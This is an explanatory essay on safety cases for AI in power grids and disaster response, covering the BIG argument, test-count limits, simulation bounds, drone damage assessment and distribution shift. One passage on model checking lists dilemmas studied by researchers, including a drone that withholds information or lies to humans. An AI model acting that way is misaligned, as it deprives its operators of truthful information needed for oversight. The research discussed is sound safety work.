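The owner of a load-shedding controller has no long record of real events, so it must combine many partial pieces of evidence. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and gas adopted it after the Piper Alpha explosion, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017.

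Safety cases came into use as regulators moved from checking compliance with detailed rules to setting goals and leaving each operator to show how it met them. Regulators reasoned that the people who build and run a system know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry. This approach suits AI, whose detailed standards are still unfinished. Its drawback is that the organisation with the most to gain from approval also writes the argument for it.

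### The parts of a safety case

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a case as claims, evidence and argument. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "this relay disconnects the line within 100 milliseconds of an overload". Evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects the evidence to the claims through a hierarchy of steps. Each step derives a broader claim from narrower ones, up to the top claim that the system is acceptably safe.

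Every claim also has a context, which states what the system is, where it runs and who uses it. The top claim therefore depends on who makes it, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains. A supplier claims that its component has certain safety properties, a manufacturer claims that the whole system is safe for its intended use, and an operating company claims that the system is safe as actually used. The manufacturer can build its case on the supplier's, and stated assumptions link the two. For example, if a vendor assumes that grid measurements are less than a minute old, the grid company has to show that they are in its own control room.

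A good case also records the doubts that could defeat it. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls these defeaters. For example, "The tests used new relays, and contacts wear with age" is a defeater for the claim about the relay. In a finished case, each defeater has been either refuted with further argument and evidence or openly accepted as a remaining risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want each step to be deductive, so that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be. Suppose a company claims that its grid meets the N-1 rule and supports this by showing that no line would overload. This step is not deductive, because a voltage could still fall out of range. Writing the argument this way makes such gaps easier to find.

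### What machine learning changes

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise conventional safety engineering in eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system must do, look for hazards, and set safety requirements. They then check that these requirements deal with all the hazards, specify how the system will work, and verify that the finished system meets the requirements. Finally, they bring this work together in a safety case.

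Learned models are difficult to specify and verify because they are opaque. Developers resort to testing them from the outside, with random inputs or deliberate attempts to make them fail, but Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests give very low confidence.

Aviation experience suggests that the steps before verification need at least as much attention as verification itself. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that software met its requirements, and they trace the failures to the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Verification still matters for AI, because machine learning lacks aviation's mature, if slow and expensive, way of doing it. But a company could test a neural network thoroughly and still miss a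 serious hazard.

Most evidence about a learned model comes from its results on a set of data, so the safety case must also justify the data. In an example from Habli and colleagues, researchers gradually added haze to images and measured the accuracy of several image classifiers. The best classifier at one level of haze was not the best at another, so a single accuracy figure would have been a poor basis for choosing between them.

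The context is also harder to write for a learned model. A relay's operating conditions, the situations for which engineers designed it and argued its safety, may be a short list of temperature, voltage and current ranges. For a learned model, they include anything that could make new inputs unlike the training data, such as a new solar farm or a changed network layout. Each retrained version also needs new evidence, which is one reason Habli and colleagues want safety cases to change along with the system.

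### York's BIG argument, from ethics down to data

Habli and colleagues at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy developed the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), a template for the whole safety case of an AI system. It starts with the system's effects on people and works down to the model and its data, so a reader can trace a technical figure back to the harm it is meant to prevent.

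**Ethics.** The top claim is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on human autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. Supporting claims include that no group bears only the risks and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. A load-shedding scheme that kept the grid stable by always disconnecting the same district could violate the top claim. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

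**The system.** The next claim is that the system is safe enough throughout its working life, both inside and outside its operating conditions. Engineers identify hazards and write safety requirements to address them. The York paper gives the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires and sends alerts to the ground. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To reduce this risk, the system must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. The other hazard is that crews go to a fire that doesn't exist, so the system must send no more than 52 false alerts a month, the average for an existing service.

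These figures need to be justified. The 95%, for example, applies only to fires that the instrument captures, so it excludes a fire that occurs between two satellite passes. The limit on false alerts holds them to the current rate, which is a sensible benchmark, but that rate may already send out too many crews needlessly. The BIG argument marks the points where a safety case should include a separate argument for why such choices deserve confidence.

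Engineers translate the system's requirements into requirements for the learned model. The work has six stages: defining the model's role in the hazards, setting its safety requirements, justifying the data, training, verification and deployment. A hazard can change how the model is trained. For example, sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can be dangerous for patients with sepsis. One model that recommended vasopressor doses for these patients suggested large changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3% of the same cases. Researchers added a penalty for large changes, gave the model information about the relative change in dose, and retrained it. The retrained model recommended large changes in 8% of cases.

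That is an improvement, but the new rate is still more than twice the clinicians'. Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how a large change affects patients and whether a nurse would catch it, so that judgment belongs in the system argument.

Systems built on general-purpose large language models may need a further argument, because the model's developer didn't know where others would use it. In the York template, which adapts earlier work by Clymer and colleagues, the developer argues for each worrying capability either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. An assistant that explains grid alarms would still need its own argument about alarms, since general tests of a language model are poor evidence that it will read a substation's alarm list correctly. Habli and colleagues note that arguments of this kind are at an early stage and have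 not yet had independent scrutiny.

The BIG argument is useful mainly for keeping these levels connected. It does not define how much evidence is enough at any level, which is the question Ofgem put to the energy industry.

### A worked case: switching advice for a grid operator

In this hypothetical case, with assumed figures, a grid company wants to use a learned topology recommender to relieve overloaded lines. The company's top claim is that no more than one in 1,000 of the recommendations operators see would endanger people or the electricity supply if carried out, and that overloads last no longer than they do without the tool.

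The context limits the claim to a specific version of the model and one region of 40 substations, with at most two lines out for maintenance and complete measurements less than a minute old. A conventional power-flow solver checks every recommendation before a trained operator sees it and decides whether to act on it.

| Hazard | Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching overloads a line or breaks the N-1 rule | The solver rejects every unsafe recommendation, including those unsafe only partway through the switching | Comparison of the solver with measured flows; replays of past congestion; simulated failures | The record of the network may be wrong |
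| Switching puts voltage on equipment under repair | Locks and earthing on site protect the crew, whatever the tool recommends | Inspection records for the existing safety procedure | A crew may skip a step |
| An overload lasts longer because the operator relies on the tool | Operators relieve overloads as quickly with the tool as without it, even when it gives no useful answer | Timed exercises in a training simulator, some with a deliberately faulty tool | Operators are more alert during an exercise |

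The case relies very little on the learned model to prevent the overload hazard. If the solver works and has the right data, it will reject a bad proposal however the model arrived at it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach, which they call the dependability perspective. Engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that they can assure by conventional methods. The model's quality still matters for the third hazard, because a tool whose proposals mostly fail the check will waste the operator's time.

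The argument that the maintenance crew is protected is even more familiar, because the locks and earthing connections work the same way whether a person or an AI suggested the switching. The company still has to show that the tool won't lead anyone to shorten the procedure, perhaps because a recommendation on the screen looks as if somebody has already checked it.

The weakest part of the case is the record of which switches are open and which lines are in service. Suppose site checks show that this record is wrong for one recommendation in 200, and that one in ten of these errors would let an unsafe recommendation past the solver. The risk from bad data alone is then 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which is half of the risk allowed by the top claim. All other sources of risk must fit within the remaining half. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components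 in System Assurance* (2021) similarly emphasizes dividing a safety target for the whole system into numerical requirements for its components.

The estimate of one in ten is the least certain number in the calculation. If the true figure is three in ten, the risk from bad data rises to 0.0015 and the top claim is false. The errors may also cluster in storms, when communications fail and switches change position often, and a yearly average would hide this. Further testing of the neural network would not help, because it and the solver read the same faulty record.

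The company can withdraw the tool whenever too many measurements are missing, but it would then lose the tool on some of the days when operators most need help. It can require staff to confirm the position of the relevant switches by telephone or camera, which takes time during an overload. Or it can accept the risk and say so. The company still has to choose, but the safety case directs its attention to the network record rather than the model's accuracy.

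### What 3,000 trials can show

Suppose the company wants to prove the one-in-1,000 figure by testing alone. As with the trial counts for safety integrity levels, 95% confidence after n independent trials with no failures requires (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05. For p = 0.001, that takes 2,995 trials, or about 3,000. The 95% means that a system that really failed once in 1,000 times would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. If one failure does occur, the company needs about 4,700 trials in all to support the same claim. If it retrains the model to fix the fault, it has to start the trials again.

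At 20 recommendations a day, 3,000 trials would take 150 days, which is feasible. But the average failure rate can hide a much higher rate when the grid is under severe stress. If only 1% of recommendations come in those conditions, the 3,000 trials include 30 of them. Thirty successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 10% under stress. Collecting 3,000 stressed cases would take 300,000 recommendations, or 41 years. Even this is optimistic, because recommendations made five minutes apart on the same hot afternoon are hardly independent.

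Bloomfield and Rushby consider statistical testing very demanding even at the one-in-1,000 level. Testers have to choose cases at random, with each kind of situation appearing as often as it will in use. They also need a test set-up that reproduces the real environment and a reliable way to tell success from failure. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours, roughly the standard for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft, would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years.

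Regulators nevertheless approve aircraft, because manufacturers don't rely on tests alone. Without other information, a system that has run for n hours without failing has only about even odds of running for another n hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers have examined the design closely enough to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same n hours justify expecting about 10n more without a failure. A modest amount of testing can then support the first year of operation, and experience in that year can support the next.

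The developer of a learned model can't easily claim this benefit, because they usually know that the model makes errors and cannot inspect the design to show that none of them is dangerous. In the worked case, the company could reasonably claim prior confidence in the solver and the locks, which is another reason to base most of the argument on them.

Simulation seems to offer a way round the shortage of stressed cases, since a computer might run 3,000 of them overnight. However, the results apply only to situations that the simulator represents properly. Let q be the share of real situations that it does not. If simulated tests show a failure probability below p, and the company cautiously assumes that the AI could fail every time in the missing situations, then the overall bound is

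p(1 − q) + q

With p = 0.001 and q = 0.01, this comes to about 0.011, eleven times the simulated result. A million more runs would reduce p but not q. To reduce q, engineers have to compare the simulator with real disturbances, which are the rare events they lacked in the first place.

Assuming that the AI fails in every missing situation is harsh. Engineers may have good reasons to relax that assumption, but they would have to include those reasons in the safety case. Simulation is more convincing when it finds a failure, because one reproducible dangerous recommendation is enough to disprove a claim, while thousands of good ones may only mean that the simulator leaves out situations in which the AI would fail.

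### Search areas for rescue drones

The same method applies to an AI that assigns search areas to rescue drones after an earthquake, but the evidence is harder to obtain. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a test environment in which one operator supervises a fleet of drones searching for an unknown number of victims. Each drone flies back and forth over its area in strips, taking images. Because drones have difficulty recognising victims outdoors, the operator has to approve each suspected sighting. The operator also has to deal with malfunctioning drones.

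A suitable top claim might be that the team finds survivors at least as quickly with the AI as with a trained coordinator's plan. One hazard is that the AI treats an area as searched when someone is still there. Another is that a drone falls on people or collides with a rescue helicopter.

A power-flow solver can calculate whether a proposed switching action will overload a line, but no equivalent tool can check an assignment for the first hazard, because survivors' locations can't be calculated. Real missions also provide poor feedback, since rescuers may never learn whom they missed. The best evidence would probably come from field exercises with dummies or volunteers in known locations, repeated in different terrain and weather.

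The weakest assumption is likely to be the detection rate. Suppose an area has a 30% chance of containing a survivor, and the AI assumes that one pass finds a survivor 80% of the time. After a pass with no sighting, it lowers the chance to 8% (0.06 / 0.76) and sends the drone elsewhere. But if trees and dust have cut the detection rate to 50%, the remaining chance is 18% (0.15 / 0.85). The AI has moved on from an area that is more than twice as likely to contain a survivor as it calculated, even though its assignment program worked as designed.

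Formal evidence can help more with hard limits on the drones' behaviour. In model checking, engineers describe a system as a finite set of states, such as a drone waiting, searching or returning. They write the required property, such as "no drone enters closed airspace without the operator's permission", as a logical formula. A program then checks whether the property holds in every state the model can reach. If it does not, the program can usually produce a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. Eleven agents with six states each have 6¹¹, or about 363 million, combinations, too many for a person to check.

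Abeywickrama, Cirstea and Ramchurn applied this technique to teams of people and drones in a 2019 paper at the RO-MAN robotics conference. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) extends their work to two teams, totalling 11 agents, searching for casualties or resources in a disaster. The researchers used a model checker called MCMAS to examine safety, human control and ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, a technical fault may make a drone crash into people. Others involve a drone that conflicts with a human's authority, or one that withholds information or lies.

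In the article's opening example, a drone with a failing battery is flying above a full football stadium. It can come down on the crowd or climb into the path of a small passenger plane. The researchers write down principles such as doing no harm, and the checker's traces and simulations show an engineer which actions those principles allow and why, but they do not establish that the principles are right. The explanations are also meant for the engineer, so a coordinator would need a different kind of explanation during an emergency.

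In a safety case, a successful check would support a sub-claim such as "the decision rules never send a drone into closed airspace". The check covers every situation in the model, including combinations that no tester thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proof stronger in principle than statistical testing, provided that the case deals with doubts about the proof's assumptions. These doubts are serious for rescue drones, because a real drone may have wrong position data or lose its radio link, and the proof then applies to a model that no longer matches the drone.

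A check of decision rules also does not cover the neural network that looks for victims. Researchers have begun to apply formal methods to neural networks as well. In *veriFIRE*, Amir, Freund and colleagues (2022) tried to verify the consistency of an airborne wildfire detector that contains two deep neural networks. Consistency here means that if the detector classifies a fire correctly, it will continue to do so when the fire becomes more intense. This check is worth making, but a detector could pass it and still miss many fires from the start.

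### Bias, paperwork and the skill to judge

Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. A team whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety-case writers to search for defeaters, write counter-cases arguing that the system is unsafe, and ask how much a piece of evidence should change anyone's mind.

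Suppose an assessor thinks a switching tool is as likely to be safe as unsafe. A safe tool would pass a replay of ordinary days 99% of the time, and an unsafe one 90% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the tool is safe from 50% to only 52%. If the test replays storms with missing data, and a safe tool would still pass 99% of the time but an unsafe one only 10%, a pass raises the probability from 50% to 91%. Both results would look equally good in a list of completed tests.

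This is a strong reply in terms of method, but it is weaker if the same team writes both the case and the defeaters, because people can easily choose doubts they already know how to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend independence and diverse opinions about the case. For a controller that can disconnect a city, it seems reasonable to pay someone outside the project to write the counter-case.

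Another complaint is that companies produce the document and change nothing else. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The review that followed identified the danger that safety cases could become a bureaucratic paper exercise. Habli and colleagues accept this danger but reply that a safety case is a way of thinking about and managing safety, and that the written report is only part of it.

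This reply is fair but a little too convenient, since a defender can say after any failure that the organisation lacked the right mindset. The reply becomes more useful when the safety case includes figures that the company must keep checking. In the worked case, the company could compare its network record with site checks every month and withdraw the tool if errors exceeded one in 200. An auditor could then see whether the safety case affects daily operations.

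Even an honest, up-to-date safety case needs a competent assessor. A grid inspector may understand the N-1 rule but be unable to judge whether a training set covers enough winter evenings, while a machine-learning specialist may be able to judge the data but not know the rule. Since assurance cases are often very large, Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a short statement of why the system is safe and under what conditions. They also suggest keeping answered defeaters in the file, so assessors can see whether someone has already considered their doubts. These measures save assessors time but don't give them expertise they lack.

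The nuclear sector has tried to build that knowledge through shared examples. The RAIN Autonomy and Verification Working Group, which studies robotics and AI for nuclear work, held a workshop at Culham Science Centre in March 2022 and provided a template safety case for robots in nuclear environments. The University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) reports a demonstration at which the Centre for Assuring Autonomy presented its work on assuring the safety of a robotic arm to regulators and industry professionals. Regulators can study such an example and question its makers before having to decide on a real application.

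Grid and emergency regulators could copy this approach cheaply. Its value is still uncertain, because good attendance at a workshop doesn't show that assessors make better decisions afterwards. The technical lessons will also transfer only in part, because people can often stop a robotic arm that behaves oddly and investigate, while customers continue to draw power when a control-room tool stops.

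Critics also object to the lack of robust evidence that safety cases make industries safer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little, and say that organisations adopt safety cases because the idea seems sound. Industries that took up safety cases after a disaster usually changed their rules, management and equipment as well, so the effect of the safety cases is hard to isolate.

Published safety cases would let outsiders judge the quality of the arguments. Habli and colleagues say that case studies of actual AI systems are urgently needed. They note that Anthropic and other developers of advanced AI have begun to publish preliminary safety cases, but these concern the general capabilities of their models. None of the works discussed here contains a complete safety case for an AI in service on a power grid or in disaster response. The wildfire satellite is a worked example, and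 the drone study is a research model. Grid companies and emergency services may have confidential safety cases, but the public and other operators cannot learn from those.

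## Conditions the tests did not cover: new events and interacting systems

A safety case covers only a system's operating conditions, the situations its designers planned for. For a load forecaster, these might be temperatures between −15 and 38°C, weather readings less than an hour old, and a grid with nearly all its customers connected. Software can check limits like these automatically. Other conditions are never written down because nobody thinks of them. Before 2020, for example, few specifications for load forecasters probably stated the assumption that offices and factories would be open on weekdays.

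### Three ways of leaving the operating conditions

A learned model estimates an outcome y, such as electricity demand, from inputs x, such as temperature and the time of day. The probability of any combination of the two is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each outcome is once the input is known. A model learns from the combinations in its training data. If either factor later changes, statisticians call it distribution shift, and past test results become a poor guide.

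In the simplest case, the system's inputs differ from its training data. The Center on Global Energy Policy warns that power-sector data from one region could work poorly in another because the weather or terrain differs.

The physical system can also change while the inputs still look familiar. Suppose households install 1,000 megawatts of rooftop solar panels. The forecasting model's inputs for a sunny day in May look the same as before, but at noon customers may draw almost 1,000 megawatts less from the grid. Older, non-AI forecasting models have this problem too. Power Technology reports a growing gap, in the hundreds of megawatts, between their forecasts and actual demand. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes the rapid expansion of data centres, which raise demand instead.

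Finally, people, companies and other automated systems may start to behave differently, sometimes because of the AI itself. A program that learned from ordinary traffic might send every evacuating driver down the same quiet road and congest it. Developers cannot find this problem by testing one copy of the program alone.

A serious flood causes all three changes within hours. Cameras record scenes that the model has never processed, lines and substations drop out of the network, and residents flee or start generators. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI typically handles the kinds of uncertainty that past data can represent, and that cascading failures and real surprises fall outside them. They write that when no learned rule fits, a system may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically.

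In *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which a hurricane damages a power grid and the AI managing the grid then makes the damage worse. They knew of no widely publicised disaster that AI had caused or helped to cause, so the available evidence comes from field use, forecasts of past events and simulations.

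### Drone images after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

After a hurricane, drone teams can collect more images than anyone has time to examine. At recent disasters in the United States, they delivered 47 to 369 gigabytes a day and often had to carry the data to decision-makers by hand. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes the first known operational use of machine learning to assess building damage from images taken by small drones.

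The model places each building in one of five damage classes. Its training data were 17,624 labelled buildings from six disasters, and its test data were 4,092 buildings from four others. Testing on different disasters was a good choice because held-out images from the same disasters would have looked much more like the training data.

The best of the eight models they compared had a macro F1 score of 0.554, against 0.175 for random guessing. The F1 score for one class is

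F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of buildings given a label that deserve it, and R is the share of buildings deserving the label that receive it. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If half the buildings that a model labels "destroyed" really are destroyed, and it finds 62% of all the destroyed buildings, its score for that class is about 0.55. As with AIDR's message sorting, this is good enough to help a coordinator decide where to look first, but not to decide which households get help.

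A Florida response team flew the drones in 2024. The model assessed 222 buildings in Suwannee County after Hurricane Debby (Category 1) and 193 in Lafayette and Taylor counties after Hurricane Helene (Category 4). The computation took about 18 minutes for all 415, or 2.6 seconds a building. Manzini and colleagues give no accuracy score for these buildings; the accuracy they report comes from tests on earlier disasters. They also acknowledge that they have not yet meaningfully measured the system's effect on the response.

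The team met four problems in the field:

- The images varied from 1.65 to 25.3 centimetres per pixel, while drone images usually have 2 to 5, and this made the model less accurate.
- The map outlines of buildings did not line up with the images, which reduced performance by at least 39.1% and forced staff to correct the outlines by hand.
- Poor wireless connections delayed both the images and the results.
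- Decision-makers could not use the first output formats in their existing software.

The researchers had tested for misaligned outlines, but in the test these lowered the score only from 0.554 to 0.524, or about 5%. The field and test figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the gap between them suggests that a test can include the right problem and still badly understate its effect.

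Manzini and colleagues argue that because disasters are exceptional, they produce data unlike the training data, so the model's behaviour is undefined and could worsen existing inequalities. They conclude that developers must assume the risk is always present and that, with technical remedies still in development, human oversight is the only practical safeguard in the near term. In both hurricanes, people with technical and disaster experience inspected every result before it went to emergency managers.

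This is a sensible precaution for 415 buildings, but it would be difficult to maintain after a larger disaster. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds per building, 415 buildings take about three and a half hours, and 100,000 take more than 800 hours. The researchers say relying on their own team is not sustainable. Reviewers also see only the drone images, and in earlier work, damage labels based on images sometimes differed from the results of ground inspections.

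Future reviewers may also pay less attention to the model's errors than its developers did. The team trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies, who asked only one question about how the model had been evaluated. They were more interested in whether its output would fit their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

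### Forecasts of record heat

Weather forecasting is a good place to test whether learned models do worst on events more extreme than any in their training data, because forecasters can compare AI with physics-based models on the same days. The results so far are mixed. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites one study that found AI models less able to predict record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Another, by Olivetti and Messori, found them marginally better on the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events.

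The disagreement may come partly from different definitions of "extreme." About 18 days a year fall in the hottest 5%, so decades of training data contain hundreds of them for each place, but a record by definition has no precedent there.

A forecast that gives only one number can also hide the risk of a record. Suppose the record temperature is 42°C, and tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 44°C and an 80% chance of reaching 38°C. A model that gives one number and minimises its average squared error will forecast 39.2°C, and it will appear to have missed the record if the temperature reaches 44°C. A probabilistic model can report a 20% chance of a record, which gives a grid operator a reason to arrange extra reserve.

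*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of this second kind over land worldwide with the ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of physics-based forecasts that together show a range of possible outcomes. The AI models did better on heat extremes, including records, in every region and at every forecast length considered. They missed fewer records, and their stated probabilities of extreme heat were closer to how often it occurred. The result held when the researchers statistically corrected the physics-based forecasts and when they used observations from weather stations.

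*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* reaches a compatible result for single-number forecasts. This 2026 study scores the information in a forecast rather than how closely the raw forecast matches the observed value. For example, a model that always predicts temperatures 3°C too low on the hottest days can still be useful, because a user can correct for the error. By this measure, AI models had greater potential accuracy than physics-based ones for record-breaking events.

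These results weaken the general claim that AI fails on anything unprecedented. One plausible explanation is that the physics of the atmosphere is the same on a record day, so the relationship between today's weather and tomorrow's still holds even though the inputs are unusual. However, a grid operator also has to estimate demand from temperature. An accurate forecast of 44°C is little help if the demand model was built before half the city bought air conditioners. The comparison by Wessel and colleagues also covers only heat, so it is not evidence about floods or storm damage.

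### A simulated cold week in Europe

Extreme weather is also when AI on the grid could be most useful. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, simulated a bitterly cold week in Europe to estimate how much several applications would help. Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024), in *The use of AI for improving energy security*, describe the work, which used PyPSA, an open-source power-system model. RAND summarises the results for three applications:

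| Application | What the AI does | Result in the simulated week |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduction | Adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings | More than doubled energy reserves; cut average costs by about 10% |
| Load shifting | Moves flexible use, such as a washing machine, to cheaper hours | Improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand; little effect on prices |
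| Wind-farm control | Adjusts turbines automatically | Almost no savings |

Both useful applications work on the customer's side of the meter. Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence of benefits from AI on the grid's side, but they caution that their method may be the reason. They also found that combining applications does not necessarily improve every aspect of energy security.

The simulation estimates what these applications could be worth in a cold week if they work, but it does not test whether they would. RAND separately warns that an AI could make erratic decisions in an emergency that is poorly represented in its training data. A building controller that learned from mild winters might reduce heating efficiently for years and then misjudge how quickly an old office loses heat at −20°C.

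### When more operators use AI

RAND researchers also studied what happens when many companies on the same grid adopt AI. Their working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), has not been peer-reviewed. It adapts a game-theory model by Wang and colleagues in which the players are generator companies and load aggregators, which manage electricity use for groups of customers. Generator companies try to keep costs down, and aggregators gain by supplying more. Every player also incurs a large penalty if total generation does not match total consumption plus losses. The researchers define the overall score, social welfare, as the aggregators' benefits minus the generator companies' costs and the mismatch penalty.

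At each step, the model picks one player at random to change its output or consumption, unless a communications fault has cut that player off. The player chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T · u(a)) / Σ exp(T · u(b))

where u(a) is the player's payoff from that action and the sum covers every action b it can consider. The best action is the most likely, but the player sometimes makes a poor choice. A higher value of T makes poor choices rarer.

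Tapia and colleagues gave the AI-equipped players one advantage at a time. These players either considered every action while others considered only small changes, acted more often, had half as many communications faults, or chose the best action more reliably. The researchers varied the number of AI-equipped generators and aggregators from one of each to twelve of each, and also tried giving AI to only one type. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for every combination.

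Only the wider choice of actions caused the system to deteriorate. With a few AI-equipped players, the score rose and stayed near its maximum. (The working paper is inconsistent about whether "a few" means three or six of each type.) As the number of these players grew, more simulations fell into a much worse state and stayed there.

A player with a wide choice can occasionally make a very large mistake, and the next player may be unable to compensate for it or may make another. Players limited to small changes stabilised the whole system because their mistakes were small and easy for others to correct. When the researchers limited the AI-equipped players to small changes as well, the system became stable but scored lower than it did with a mixture that included a few unrestricted players.

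These results depend heavily on how the model represents AI. The decline did not occur in the version where AI chose the best action more reliably. The model contains no actual AI system, and RAND's main change to the original, in which every player could already consider all possible actions, was to restrict the players without AI. The simulations are therefore evidence that large, occasionally wrong moves can destabilise a shared system, whoever makes them. It is not known how often a real AI controller would make such moves.

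Tapia and colleagues also report that they could not fully reproduce the results of Wang and colleagues, and that their own model does not simulate overloaded lines or cascading failures, so it cannot predict a blackout. They call the findings suggestive and recommend more research. Even so, a trial with a few users may go well for reasons that disappear when everyone adopts the same technology.

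### Many batteries and one price

Controllers can also be unsafe together even when none of them makes a mistake. Suppose home batteries respond to a price that the grid operator updates every five minutes. Each battery supplies 0.5 kilowatts for every dollar per megawatt-hour that the price is above normal, and charges at the same rate when the price is below normal, up to 5 kilowatts either way. Its controller protects the battery and the household wiring, and passes every test.

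The next price depends on what the batteries have just done. If each extra megawatt of demand raises the price by 5 cents, and d is the difference between the current price and the normal one, then

next d = −(0.05 × 0.0005 × n) · d

where n is the number of batteries and 0.0005 is each battery's response in megawatts. With 10,000 batteries, the number in brackets is 0.25. A one-dollar rise is followed by a fall of 25 cents, then a rise of about 6 cents, and the disturbance dies out.

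With 60,000 batteries, the number is 1.5, so a one-dollar rise is followed by a fall of $1.50, then a rise of $2.25, and the swings grow until the batteries reach their power limit. The batteries then alternate between supplying 300 megawatts and consuming 300, a swing of 600 megawatts every five minutes. The fault is in the combination of the number of batteries, their identical response and the delay in the price, even though each battery still behaves as its designer intended.

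Real prices depend on many other things, and real customers do not all own the same battery. But companies make their equipment more alike when they buy the same controller or train different ones on the same price history. The equipment can also respond quickly. Enlit World's *AI demonstrates data centre demand management* reports that a data centre cut its load by 30% in roughly 30 seconds in a simulated emergency. That would help after a power station failed, but if twenty 100-megawatt data centres did the same because of one false signal, the grid would suddenly have 600 megawatts too much generation.

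Systems can interact this way without AI. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, conventional protection disconnected one power plant after another as the voltage rose. AI can make such interactions harder to predict, because engineers cannot tell from a learned controller's settings how it will respond.

### Monitoring, staged release, stress tests and withdrawal

*Assured autonomy* (2025) describes how grid operators plan for adverse conditions rather than typical days, and it treats monitoring and fallback as part of a system's design. This approach also suits AI facing unfamiliar conditions, and applying it starts with detecting when the system has left its intended operating conditions.

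**Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs.** Software can compare each new input with the training data and warn staff when the two differ too much. It should check combinations as well as single values. Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers of standard deviations by which temperature and demand differ from their averages, and ρ the correlation between them. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, the Mahalanobis distance D, is given by

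D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

In a region with electric heating, where ρ might be −0.9 in winter, a very cold day with very high demand (z₁ = −2, z₂ = 2) has a distance of about 2. A very warm day with equally high demand (z₁ = 2, z₂ = 2) has a distance of about 9, although neither value alone is more unusual than on the cold day. Even a simple check on image resolution would have caught some of the problem images from the hurricane drones.

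Such a monitor will miss the new rooftop solar panels, because the weather inputs still look normal. To detect this kind of change, the operator has to compare forecasts with actual demand, or run an older model alongside the new one and investigate large disagreements. Comparing forecasts with demand reveals an error only after it has occurred, and two models trained on the same outdated history may agree and both be wrong. In a disaster, by contrast, almost every input is unfamiliar, so a warning on every image would not help a reviewer choose which ones to check. Manzini and colleagues want future models to indicate when errors are likely, which would be more useful if the indications proved reliable in new disasters.

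In a staged release, an organisation can introduce AI at a few sites, examine the results and then expand. This limits the harm from early mistakes, but a quiet season may provide almost no evidence about storms. Debby caused relatively light damage to the buildings in the drone study, so a review after that storm alone would have shown little about how well the model recognised severe damage. It would be better to base expansion on how many difficult events the system has handled than on how many months it has been in service.

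Staged release can also hide interactions. A trial with 10,000 of the batteries above would succeed, but the next stage could fail. Tapia and colleagues make the same point about early successes on a grid where few operators use AI. RAND recommends that companies test AI in regulatory sandboxes before using it on the grid and report their use of AI to regulators. A sandbox that tests one company's product at a time would also miss the battery problem, but the reports could help a grid operator learn how many controllers will respond to the same signal.

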